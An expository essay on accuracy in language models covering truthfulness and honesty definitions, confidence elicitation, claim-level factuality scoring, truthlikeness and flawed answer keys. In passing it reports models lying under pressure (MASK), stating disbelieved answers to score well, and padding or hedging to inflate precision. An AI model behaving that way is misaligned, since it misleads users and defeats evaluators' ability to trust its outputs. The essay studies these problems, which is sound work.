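# Accuracy as an Epistemic Virtue in Language Models: True Claims, Stated Probabilities and How They Are Scored

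## What accuracy means for a language model, and the terms needed to discuss it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to what people type. Its output is accurate to the extent that it matches the facts. Philosophers call the qualities that make someone good at gaining and sharing knowledge "epistemic virtues", and being reliably right is an obvious candidate. Whether accuracy is an epistemic virtue in a language model depends partly on what "accurate" means, and the word has two meanings that are easily confused.

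Suppose three models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" One replies "Sydney", another replies "Canberra", and the third replies "Canberra, with 60% confidence". The first is wrong and the second is right, but the third is harder to mark. An examiner who looks only at the city will give it the same credit as the second, even though the 60% gives a reader reason to check the answer. The same examiner would have to treat "Sydney, with 60% confidence" and "Sydney, with 99% confidence" as equal failures, although a reader who trusts the 99% is misled much more badly. The examiner also can't simply mark the number true or false, because the fact that Canberra is the capital neither confirms nor refutes "60%".

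Accuracy therefore needs two definitions. A plain claim is accurate when it is true or close to the truth. A stated probability is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a true claim or to 0 for a false one, and a formula called a scoring rule determines how much more accurate.

A claim is anything true or false that a reader can fairly take an output to assert. Its truth value, v, is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The stated probability, p, is the number that the output attaches to the claim. The hedged reply has p = 0.6 and v = 1. "Sydney, with 60% confidence" has the same p but v = 0, so it does worse. A speaker also has a credence, c, which is its own degree of confidence in the claim and may differ from p. For example, a salesman who is 60% sure that a car will last the winter may well say he is 95% sure.

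### How a model produces an answer, and three ways to get a confidence from it

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop doesn't check the answer against the world unless someone has connected the model to a search tool.

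The probabilities a language model uses to generate text are probabilities of text. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans distinguishes the probability that it will rain next week from the probability that a text continues with the words "Next week it will rain". The two can easily differ. A model that is certain that Canberra is Australia's capital may still split its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so no single string gets a high probability.

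Researchers have devised many ways around this. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 of them into three families: asking the model, reading its token probabilities, and sampling it repeatedly.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks the model for its best guess and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess is to be right. The model writes "0.6" token by token, just as it writes "Canberra", so the number has no built-in link to the model's underlying probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, noticed that models seem to favour multiples of five. One can also ask for words such as "probably", but then somebody has to decide what probability each word stands for. Terranova and colleagues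 had native speakers mark a range of probabilities for each such phrase, and the English ranges were on average about 23 percentage points wide.

Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate its confidence from them instead of asking the model to state it. This is straightforward for a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.25 goes to tokens that are not options. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.75, gives A a confidence of 0.60. Free text is harder. If "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98, the whole word has probability 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49, and longer answers tend to score lower merely because they are longer. Kim and Kang correct for length with the geometric mean, here √0.49 = 0.70, though it is not obvious that 0.70 is the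 probability of anything. Companies selling access to the leading models also often withhold the logits needed for these calculations.

Sampling needs no such access. One asks the model the same question several times, with a new random draw each time, and counts how often the most common answer appears. Terranova and colleagues drew ten samples per question, so six answers of "Canberra" would give a confidence of 60%. This takes ten runs instead of one, and with free text someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Sampling can also be combined with stated confidence. One measure in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) groups the samples by equivalent answer and then averages the model's stated confidence within the largest group.

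These methods often give different numbers for the same answer, and researchers disagree about which to trust. A method is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sampling and then stated numbers. In free text, token probabilities did worse than hedging words, which Terranova and colleagues attribute to token probabilities tracking how fluent the wording is. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that stated numbers can be better calibrated than raw token probabilities in models tuned on human feedback.

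Kim and Kang may have found part of the reason for the conflict. They held a model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The token score averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 pairings of model and question set, this change reversed whether the stated number or the token score looked better calibrated. So none of these measures is clearly the model's credence, and a reported "confidence" means little unless one knows how the researchers obtained it.

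### Truth, without a theory of it

Both definitions of accuracy rely on claims being true or false. Philosophers have long argued about truth, but *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses a minimal account: the statement "S" is true if and only if S. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia. The words in quotation marks are a sentence a model could output, while the same words without them state a condition on the world, in this case on a city and its legal status.

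The account looks almost empty, so people with very different theories of truth can accept it. They disagree about why the equivalence holds. Someone who thinks truth is correspondence to the facts says it holds because the sentence corresponds to a fact about Canberra. Someone who thinks truth is coherence within a body of beliefs tries to explain it another way, and a deflationist says there is nothing further to explain. A person can mark a model's answers about capital cities without settling this disagreement.

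On this account, whether a claim is true does not depend on the speaker's confidence, popular opinion or an answer key. Evaluations have to use a ground truth, meaning the verdict that the evaluators treat as correct, and that verdict can be wrong. If the answer key listed "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the answer "Canberra" would be marked wrong but still be true. Evans suggests that a system which repeats the expert consensus might still count as truthful when the consensus is false. That seems a fair rule about what to expect of a system, but the claim's truth value is still 0.

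### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

A statement can match the world, the speaker's beliefs, or both. Evans and colleagues base three definitions on this distinction. In the logical forms below, ∀S means "for every statement S" and ⇒ means "implies".

| Property | In words | In logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Whatever the system states is true | ∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S)) |
| Honest | The system believes whatever it states | ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)) |
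| Undeluded | Whatever the system believes is true | ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ true(S)) |

An honest and undeluded system must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. No other two of these three properties guarantee the third. Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. It is honest but wrong if it says so, and dishonest if it says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, even though that statement is true.

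These definitions are all-or-nothing and apply to plain claims, but honesty extends naturally to probabilities. An honest speaker states a probability p equal to its credence c. A dishonest probability can still be closer to the truth than the speaker's credence, just as a dishonest claim can be true. For example, if a model's credence in "Canberra" is 0.6 but it states 95%, it misreports its confidence even though the stated figure is closer to v = 1.

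The definitions also have the problem that a system that believes nothing and states nothing satisfies all of them, because each is an implication whose condition such a system never meets. (A silent system with false beliefs would be truthful and honest, but deluded.) Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to aim also for systems that would state a truth if someone asked for it. They compare this to logic, where a sound system proves only truths, which a silent system does trivially, and a complete system proves all of them.

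Honesty and freedom from delusion both presuppose beliefs, and it is unclear what would count as a belief in a language model. Evans gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which might accurately predict that a scientist would answer "Yes" to some question and that a layperson would answer "No". This leaves open whether GPT-3 knows that the answer is "Yes". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) holds that a model believes a claim when it assigns the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. Applying this definition brings back the problem of measuring confidence.

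In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. They ask it about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to assert a falsehood, and they count a lie if its statement there contradicts that belief. They use "accuracy" for the match between belief and ground truth, which is close to what Evans and colleagues call being undeluded. Across 27 models, accuracy in this sense rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models came from only five families and are now old, so the fall in honesty may be due more to how particular companies trained their models than to size.

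*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" when no test of this kind is available and researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Researchers can still assess truthfulness, because they check the statement against the world and don't need to know what the speaker believes. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard partly for this reason. They also worry that if training rewards a system for stating a falsehood and penalises only dishonesty, the system can get the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood.

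### Two senses of epistemic virtue

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, intellectual virtues are the characteristics that make for an excellent thinker, and philosophers disagree about which characteristics those are. Alvin Goldman, John Greco and Ernest Sosa include reliable faculties such as perception and memory. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. A belief's target is truth, and Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. A program that picked an Australian city at random when asked for the capital and landed on "Canberra" would be accurate without being apt. The scheme covers any performance with an aim, including unintentional ones, for which the encyclopedia's example is a heartbeat. A language model could therefore in principle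 have virtues of this sort by having dependable abilities.

Lorraine Code, James Montmarquet and Linda Zagzebski understand epistemic virtues as cultivated character traits, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness. For Zagzebski these traits aim at the truth, so the motive matters as well as the result. The forum post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines a chatbot in 1543 that is asked whether Copernicus is right. One reply calls heliocentrism false to avoid angering a clergyman, which is dishonest. Another sincerely reports a view taken from the Pope's announcements, which is honest but hardly truth-seeking. Fierro and colleagues adapt Zagzebski's condition to models by requiring that a belief's cause be "motivated only by truthfulness", and they call it an open question how anyone would test for that. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal,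 Chan and colleagues (2026) count reliably virtuous behaviour as enough, whatever goes on inside the system. Van Eyghen (2025) also explores this approach in *AI Algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a public set of tests for such behaviour.

### Outputs, policies and systems

"Accurate" and "virtuous" apply to different things. Accuracy is primarily a property of an output, meaning a particular answer on a particular occasion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as what specifies the answers to give for each input. Because a language model draws its tokens at random, its policy gives each possible answer a probability. If the model answers "Canberra" six times in ten when asked for the capital of Australia, each answer is scored separately, and the policy is right 60% of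 the time on that question. The policy's overall accuracy is an average over many questions, so it depends on which questions the tester chose.

A system has a current policy and some ability to change it. Friedl and colleagues imagine a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's report. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. The output "no wind" may still be true on a calm day, but the policy of repeating the report, which had worked well, is now a bad one. A capable system that learns about the jam starts estimating the wind from the other measurements or from what is usual for the place, while a less capable one keeps repeating the gauge's reading. The two systems could have scored the same on tests run before the jam.

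Virtue, in either sense, belongs to the system. Virtue epistemologists evaluate thinkers first and explain the merit of a belief by the merit of whoever formed it, so one accurate output is at most evidence of virtue. But it can be hard to say where the system ends. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. The spokesperson is honest, but one might still say that the company has lied. A commercial chatbot may likewise combine a model with search tools, hidden instructions and other models that check its drafts, and the combined system can produce a falsehood even if no single part stated something it did not believe. A reader can still mark the output wrong without working out which component was responsible.

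## When a plain statement is accurate

An examiner can mark a one-word answer such as "Canberra" by checking it against a key. Most outputs are longer and messier, so an evaluator has to find the claims that a careful reader would attribute to the text, work out what each one means in context, compare each with the ground truth, and combine the verdicts. Every step involves choices, so two sensible evaluators can give the same text quite different marks.

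### Finding the claims

A sentence can make more than one claim. Evans and colleagues give the example "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco", which can be half right. They suggest that evaluators split such a statement into separate claims before anyone judges whether they are true. Different judges then assess the same claims, and if someone disputes the mark, it is easier to see whether the dispute is about the meaning or the facts.

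Language models now do much of this splitting of answers into claims, and they seem to be good at it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source answer, and the model had missed three others. Thirteen of the extracted claims were hard to interpret on their own, as happens when a claim says "she" without naming the person.

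Splitting can also hide mistakes that a reader would notice only by reading two claims together. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which tests how well models explain motor races from timing data, quotes a briefing by GPT-5.4 mini about two drivers, VER and RUS. The briefing says RUS pitted first, then lists VER's stop on lap 12 and RUS's on lap 13. Evans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to read each claim in the context of the earlier ones.

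It is also unclear how finely to split a statement into claims, and the facts it describes don't settle the question. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1868, when the year was 1867. An evaluator who treats this as one claim gives it 0 out of 1, while one who scores the city, day, month and year separately gives it 3 out of 4.

Evaluators may decide to ignore some claims. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions. One question asks who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. A model gave the name in the answer key, Sri Prakasa, and added that he stayed in office until 27 May 1950. Haas and colleagues instruct their automatic grader to ignore additions unless they contradict the key, so the reply counts as correct whether or not the 1950 date is right.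 This rule makes sense for testing whether a model can recall one fact, but the reply may still give readers a false date.

### Approximation and ambiguity

Evans and colleagues use "It will happen around 2pm" as an example of a vague statement. The statement is true by any ordinary standard if the event happens at 2:05, and false if it happens at 5:00. If the event happens at 2:40, it is hard to say whether the statement was true. The answer depends on why the listener wanted to know, since forty minutes matter more for a train than for a plumber's visit.

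Evaluators can decide how precise an answer must be to count as correct. For numerical answers, Haas and colleagues write an acceptable range into the answer key. Counts up to about 50 usually have to be exact, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. Under the original grading instructions, answers had to match the key to the last significant figure. A model that put the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532 counted as wrong because the key had 2,111,578.

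The ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, although the model's knowledge had not changed. (The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.) Vague replies are still a problem. If the key has 120,000 and accepts anything from 118,000 to 122,000, the new instructions count "around 100k" as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the key.

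Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, instead of drawing a line between accurate and inaccurate statements. For a clear claim, the score can be the evaluators' probability that it is true, while for a vague one such as "around 2pm", it represents "a fuzzier notion of accuracy". The forum post *Why I'm not a Bayesian* also argues for degrees of truth, partly because so many everyday claims are vague or approximate.

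Evans and colleagues use the same scores for ambiguity. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. The evaluators score each reading, weight it by how likely a listener is to adopt it, and add up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here each a is the accuracy of a reading and each w is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose 85% of listeners would think of height and 15% of volume, and the evaluators give the two readings accuracies of 0.98 and 0.02. The statement then scores 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.836. For an audience of geologists who split evenly between the readings, the same statement scores 0.50. Evans and colleagues suggest finding the weights by asking listeners how likely the system would be to say, if asked to clarify, that it had meant a given reading.

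This is a reasonable way to rank statements, but the number is hard to interpret. A score of 0.84 could belong to a clear claim that is probably true, a vague claim that is more or less right, or an ambiguous claim that most people will read correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* illustrates how such cases differ with the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is clearly false but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague and more true than false, but it leaves a reader further from Alan's actual height.

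Forethought proposes a stricter test for AI systems, which it calls "pedantic mode". A program extracts the claims that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model's reply, given the prompt and its context, and scores each one against sources. The model gains marks for accurate, unambiguous wording and loses them for any statement that can be read as false. The sentence about Everest would lose marks even if only a few listeners thought of volume. The model could easily have written "the highest mountain above sea level" instead.

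Forethought doesn't recommend so strict a standard everywhere. For a tool that tracks the reliability of public figures, it suggests averaging a vague claim over its plausible interpretations, much as Evans and colleagues do. The difference seems justified, because a model can choose its words with the test in mind, while the person judging a politician's old remark can't reword it. But Forethought has only sketched pedantic mode, and much depends on what counts as a reasonable reading. A model that tried to rule out every misreading would write long, heavily qualified sentences. Forethought would score clarity separately and penalise hedging that hides what the model is committed to.

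### True sentences that imply something false

Suppose everyone survives a ferry accident, and a chatbot reports that "some passengers survived". This is literally true, because "some" is compatible with "all". But nearly every reader will conclude that some passengers died, since a speaker who knew that everyone had survived would normally have said so.

Evans and colleagues call their kind of truthfulness "narrow" because a system can have it and still mislead people with true statements. Broad truthfulness would rule that out, but it is harder to specify. Their weighted readings can still give the ferry report a low score. If 95% of listeners take "some" to mean "some but not all", that reading has nearly all the weight, and the report scores about 0.05.

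The method works less well when a reader understands a sentence correctly and then draws a false conclusion from it. If a ship's log has the entry "The captain was sober today", readers will suspect that he is usually drunk, though no word in the entry has a second meaning. The claim extractor could add "The captain is often drunk" to the list. But it is hard to know where to stop, because almost any true sentence will lead somebody to a false conclusion.

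Evans and colleagues suggest that users could deal with part of this problem by asking follow-up questions. If a user asks "Did any of the passengers die?", the chatbot must either correct the false impression or state a falsehood that an evaluator can mark. A suspicious user can also ask whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading. This only helps people who suspect something, and only if the system answers such questions truthfully.

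Context can also determine whether a sentence is a claim at all. If a user asks for a detective story, "The butler did it" is not a claim about any real butler, and an evaluator who marked it false would have misunderstood the exchange.

### Closeness to the truth

A claim with a clear meaning can be false by a little or by a lot. The solar system has eight planets, so "There are nine planets" is false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that it is much closer to the truth than "There are nine billion planets". Among true claims, "between seven and nine planets" is closer to the whole truth than "at least zero planets".

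Philosophers call a claim's closeness to the truth its truthlikeness, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. "There are at least zero planets" is certain to be true, so it would get the top mark from Evans and colleagues, but it contains almost no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* notes that people who know there are eight planets give "There are seven planets" a probability of zero, yet it can still be more truthlike than some things they know to be true.

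Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define truthlikeness in the early 1960s. He wanted to explain how science could make progress by replacing one false theory with another. He divided a theory's consequences into true and false ones. He counted theory A as closer to the truth than theory B if A had all of B's true consequences and more, without any additional false ones, or if A had fewer false consequences without losing any true ones.

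Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed in 1974 that Popper's definition fails because, under it, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof, which is easier to follow with an example about the weather. Suppose that it is hot, rainy and windy.

If we try to improve the false theory "It is cold" by adding the truth "It is rainy", the new theory gains a true consequence, "It is rainy". But it also gains a false one, "It is cold and rainy", which did not follow from the old theory. The same happens with any other truth we add, because we can always join it to a falsehood that the theory already implies.

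Changing a theory from "It is cold and dry" to "It is cold" removes the false consequence "It is dry", but it also removes "If it is cold, then it is dry", which followed from the old theory and does not follow from the new one. In standard logic this sentence is true, because an "if … then" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false. So one can't add truths to a false theory without adding falsehoods, or remove falsehoods without removing truths.

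If we judged a theory's closeness to the truth by its true consequences alone, as Popper was tempted to do, any addition to a false theory would improve it. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "There are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection.

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen suggested measuring how much the situation a claim describes resembles the actual one. In the weather example, one can count the mistakes. "Cold, rainy and windy" has one, and "cold, dry and still" has three. If a claim leaves something open, one can average over the possibilities it allows. "Hot and rainy" allows wind (no mistakes) and no wind (one mistake), so its average distance from the truth is 0.5.

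| Claim, when it is in fact hot, rainy and windy | True or false | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | False | 1 |
| Hot or not hot | True | 1.5 |
| Cold, dry and windy | False | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 3 |

This ranking looks sensible, particularly because it places a detailed claim with one mistake above a true claim with no content. But averaging also gives "hot or dry" a distance of 1.5, the same as "hot or not hot", although "hot or dry" is true and more informative. Ilkka Niiniluoto's alternative measure rewards informative truths more consistently, but it ranks "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", even though "cold and dry" contains one fewer mistake.

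Miller objects more generally that the number of mistakes depends on the vocabulary. Suppose we call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. "Cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", which makes three mistakes instead of one. "Cold, dry and still" becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", which makes one mistake instead of three.

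One reply is that words such as "hot" pick out real features of the world and "Minnesotan" does not. Another is that the two vocabularies describe different sets of possibilities, so the translations between them are not exact. The first reply seems good enough for marking a language model's answers, since the people who read them don't speak of Minnesotan weather. But ordinary vocabulary still doesn't determine how many mistakes the sentence about Curie's birth contains, and the standard way of scoring long answers depends on such counts.

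### Scoring long answers claim by claim

An answer with nineteen true claims and one false one is false when scored as a single long claim. That is too crude to be useful, because an answer that got everything wrong would get the same verdict. Scoring each claim separately gives 19/20, or 95%, but this doesn't reflect how serious the error is, such as when the answer is about a medicine and the false claim is the dose.

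Averages can also favour the wrong answer. Suppose one answer makes twenty claims that each have an accuracy of 0.9, while another makes nineteen claims with an accuracy of 1 and one with an accuracy of 0. The averages are 0.90 and 0.95, so the answer with the outright falsehood scores higher. Evans and colleagues suggest replacing each claim's shortfall, 1 − accuracy, with (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a larger a puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With a = 2, the shortfalls sum to 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the outright falsehood counts five times as much as all the small inaccuracies together.

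*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) popularized claim-by-claim scoring. It splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. A text's score, called precision, is the share of its facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it responds to. When people checked biographies written by three models, InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%. The paper also introduced an automatic version with an error of less than 2% and used it to score 6,500 texts from 13 other models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

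According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The dose example violates the second assumption. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) therefore takes the importance of claims into account.

Another problem with precision is that a model can raise it by saying less, as Min and colleagues acknowledged at the time. A model that states only one safe fact gets 100%. A model can also raise its precision by padding an answer with obvious truths, as Evans and colleagues warn. Adding twenty of them to the answer about the medicine raises its precision from 95% to 97.5% without making the dose any safer.

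Researchers have therefore added a measure of coverage, or recall, which is the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. In the simple version that *FactCorrector* (2026) describes, recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, a chosen target number of facts, up to a maximum of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. With K = 30, the answer with nineteen true claims out of twenty has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.76. The single safe fact has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.03 and an F1 of 0.06.

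This still doesn't check whether the claims are the ones that a reader needed, and it requires a way to choose K. One earlier method set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so the standard depended on the models under test. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build a list of reference facts instead. They retrieve documents relevant to the question, have a language model extract facts from them, and merge near-duplicates. Another model then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its relevance to the question and one for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into an importance weight.

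The weights can change recall a lot. Suppose the list has one fact with top ratings and four minor ones, each with a relevance of 2 and a centrality of 1. If the two ratings count equally, the major fact has a weight of 1 and each minor fact has a weight of 0.125. An answer that includes only the major fact has an unweighted recall of 1/5, or 20%, and a weighted recall of 1/1.5, or 67%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models that are now old or small. In biographies and in a mixed set of writing tasks called LongForm, all six had higher precision than recall. On LongFact, a set of questions across 38 topics, three had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per LongFact answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. With the extra claims, Gemini's recall was less than two points higher (44.4% against 42.6%) and its precision was ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%).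 So making more claims does not help much once a model has no relevant ones left to add.

The absolute numbers are less reliable. No model's biographies exceeded 14.1% precision, although the much older ChatGPT had reached 58% in the test by Min and colleagues, and newer models are unlikely to be that much less accurate. Jafari and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the documents they retrieved support it. These documents neither supported nor contradicted the largest group of claims, many of which may have been true.

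Newer benchmarks often report the two quantities separately. For questions about images, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores both how many essential facts an answer covers and whether it avoids contradictions. Gemini models did better on coverage and GPT models on avoiding contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7% for coverage and 58.8% for avoiding contradictions. The automatic grader's coverage scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with those of human graders, which is good enough to compare groups of models, but the score for a single answer could still be quite wrong.

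*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects to methods that treat an answer as a flat list of true-or-false checks, because such a list can't represent order or grouping. First-aid instructions in which every step is correct but two are swapped might get full marks. The paper proposes a structured rubric instead. That should help where people know in advance what a complete answer looks like, though someone still has to decide how much an omission matters compared with a mistake. The right balance surely depends on the use, since a prescription with a wrong dose may be worse than none, but a literature search with one wrong entry is still useful.

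### Who decides what is true

All these scores depend on an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Haas and colleagues audited SimpleQA and cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000, but most of the removed questions had nothing wrong with their answers. Many were near-duplicates (119 of them were about when a Colombian municipality was founded), and others relied on websites whose owners restrict AI companies' use of their content.

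The later check for conflicting sources removed 101 of the remaining 1,218 questions (8.3%) because their answers were ambiguous or conflicting, and then 44 questions with numerical answers (3.9% of those left). Haas and colleagues also corrected some answer keys without removing the question. These percentages probably overstate the error rate of the original collection, because in earlier stages the auditors had preferred to keep questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a wrong key is one reason all three might fail. Still, removing the doubtful questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

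Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design to flag suspicious questions, and describes three common kinds of bad label. Some come from how a benchmark was built. In RM-Bench, which tests whether a program can pick the better of two responses, the answer key sometimes ranks a very short response above a detailed one with a deliberate error, even though the short one may be less useful. Other labels repeat mistakes from older benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The rest are on questions with no single best answer.

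Language models can help find such errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four models to look for doubtful labels in fact-checking benchmarks, and five of its authors then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They corrected the clear mistakes and moved the ambiguous cases into a separate dataset. Separating the ambiguous cases seems better than forcing a verdict on them, though the method can't find an error that the models and the reviewers all share.

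Some questions have no agreed answer to score against. Informed people disagree, for example, about how minimum wages affect unemployment. Evans and colleagues use this example and suggest that evaluators should penalise a confident claim on either side and accept a suitably cautious one. A model can also make claims that are easier to check, such as what surveys of economists have found. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources they trust, or labelling the topic as controversial. If users choose the sources, however, two users could get opposite verdicts on the same sentence, and at most one would be right.

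Facts also change. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified include an example question about how many citations a famous paper has, with 120,000 as the answer key. That number will go out of date as people continue to cite the paper. A good question specifies the date, as the one about Edinburgh Castle does with 2018. Answers can also change because a definition does. The number of planets went from nine to eight when astronomers changed the definition of a planet, so an evaluator has to know which definition a text uses before marking it.

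A harder problem arises when a model knows more than its graders. If graders penalise claims they can't verify, users lose the benefit of the model's knowledge, but if they accept those claims, the model can make false ones without penalty. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought this was not yet a practical problem because a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but we can no longer safely assume that.

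Sometimes checking an answer is easier than finding it. Scientists can test a predicted protein structure in a laboratory, and weak chess players can compare two chess programs by having them play each other. For claims without such a check, Evans and colleagues suggest using trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones, or certifying a system's training method instead of its individual statements. Both suggestions assume that a system that is truthful where humans can check it will also be truthful where they can't, and Evans and colleagues say it is very unclear whether this holds.

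### Credibility and truth

One might object that none of these tests measures truth. An evaluator compares an output with a key, a set of documents or a panel's opinion, so a high score shows only that the judge found the output credible. Suppose nearly everyone believes something false and would hate to give it up. The people who write the test probably believe it too, and a company whose model contradicts it will have angry customers. A model that repeats the error will then score better than one that doesn't. If the model also has to be consistent, it may have to state further falsehoods to support the first.

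Evans and colleagues accept that any way of judging truth will make errors, and they worry that governments or other powerful groups could take control of it. They propose that evaluators publish their reasoning, hear evidence in defence of disputed statements and keep reviewing old verdicts. They would also let AI systems express unpopular views with suitable caution. For example, a system could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Allowing such statements should make it easier to discover that a consensus is wrong, although people may still pay less attention to a true claim made cautiously than to a false one made confidently.

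Forethought's more practical reply is to recommend changing the evaluation methods from time to time, to make it harder for developers to exploit the quirks of any one test. It also argues that an imperfect test can still be better than none. Haas and colleagues closed one such loophole, in which a model might get credit for listing several possible answers if one of them was right. The revised instructions count a reply as no attempt unless it commits to one answer.

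The audits also count against the strongest version of the objection, that evaluators can only measure agreement with the key. If that were true, nobody could have discovered that the key was wrong. Haas and colleagues discovered it by consulting other sources, and anyone who doubts those sources can look for better ones.

I think the objection is nevertheless right about what a score directly measures, and its importance depends on the subject.

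## What a stated probability claims about the world

If a model says that rain is 70% likely tomorrow, tomorrow's weather can't show whether that probability was right. Rain would be equally consistent with a forecast of 60%, and a dry day is consistent with 70%. A single outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The same applies to settled facts, so the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital neither confirms nor refutes a stated probability of 60% that it is.

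On the minimal account of truth, "Rain is 70% likely" is true if and only if rain is 70% likely, but this does little to explain what kind of fact that would be. It could be a fact about the speaker, chance, the evidence or the rain itself. Which forecasts are accurate often depends on which of these four readings is used.

### Four readings of "70% likely"

On the credence reading, the forecast means "My credence in rain is 0.7". It is accurate if the speaker has that credence, whether or not it rains. This explains why a forecaster who says 70% while privately expecting a dry day is dishonest, but it makes accuracy too easy. Someone who was sincerely 70% sure that the Moon is made of cheese would be making an accurate claim. The reading also fails to explain how forecasters can disagree. If one gives rain 70% and another gives it 20%, both may have described their own credences correctly,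 yet they seem to disagree about the rain.

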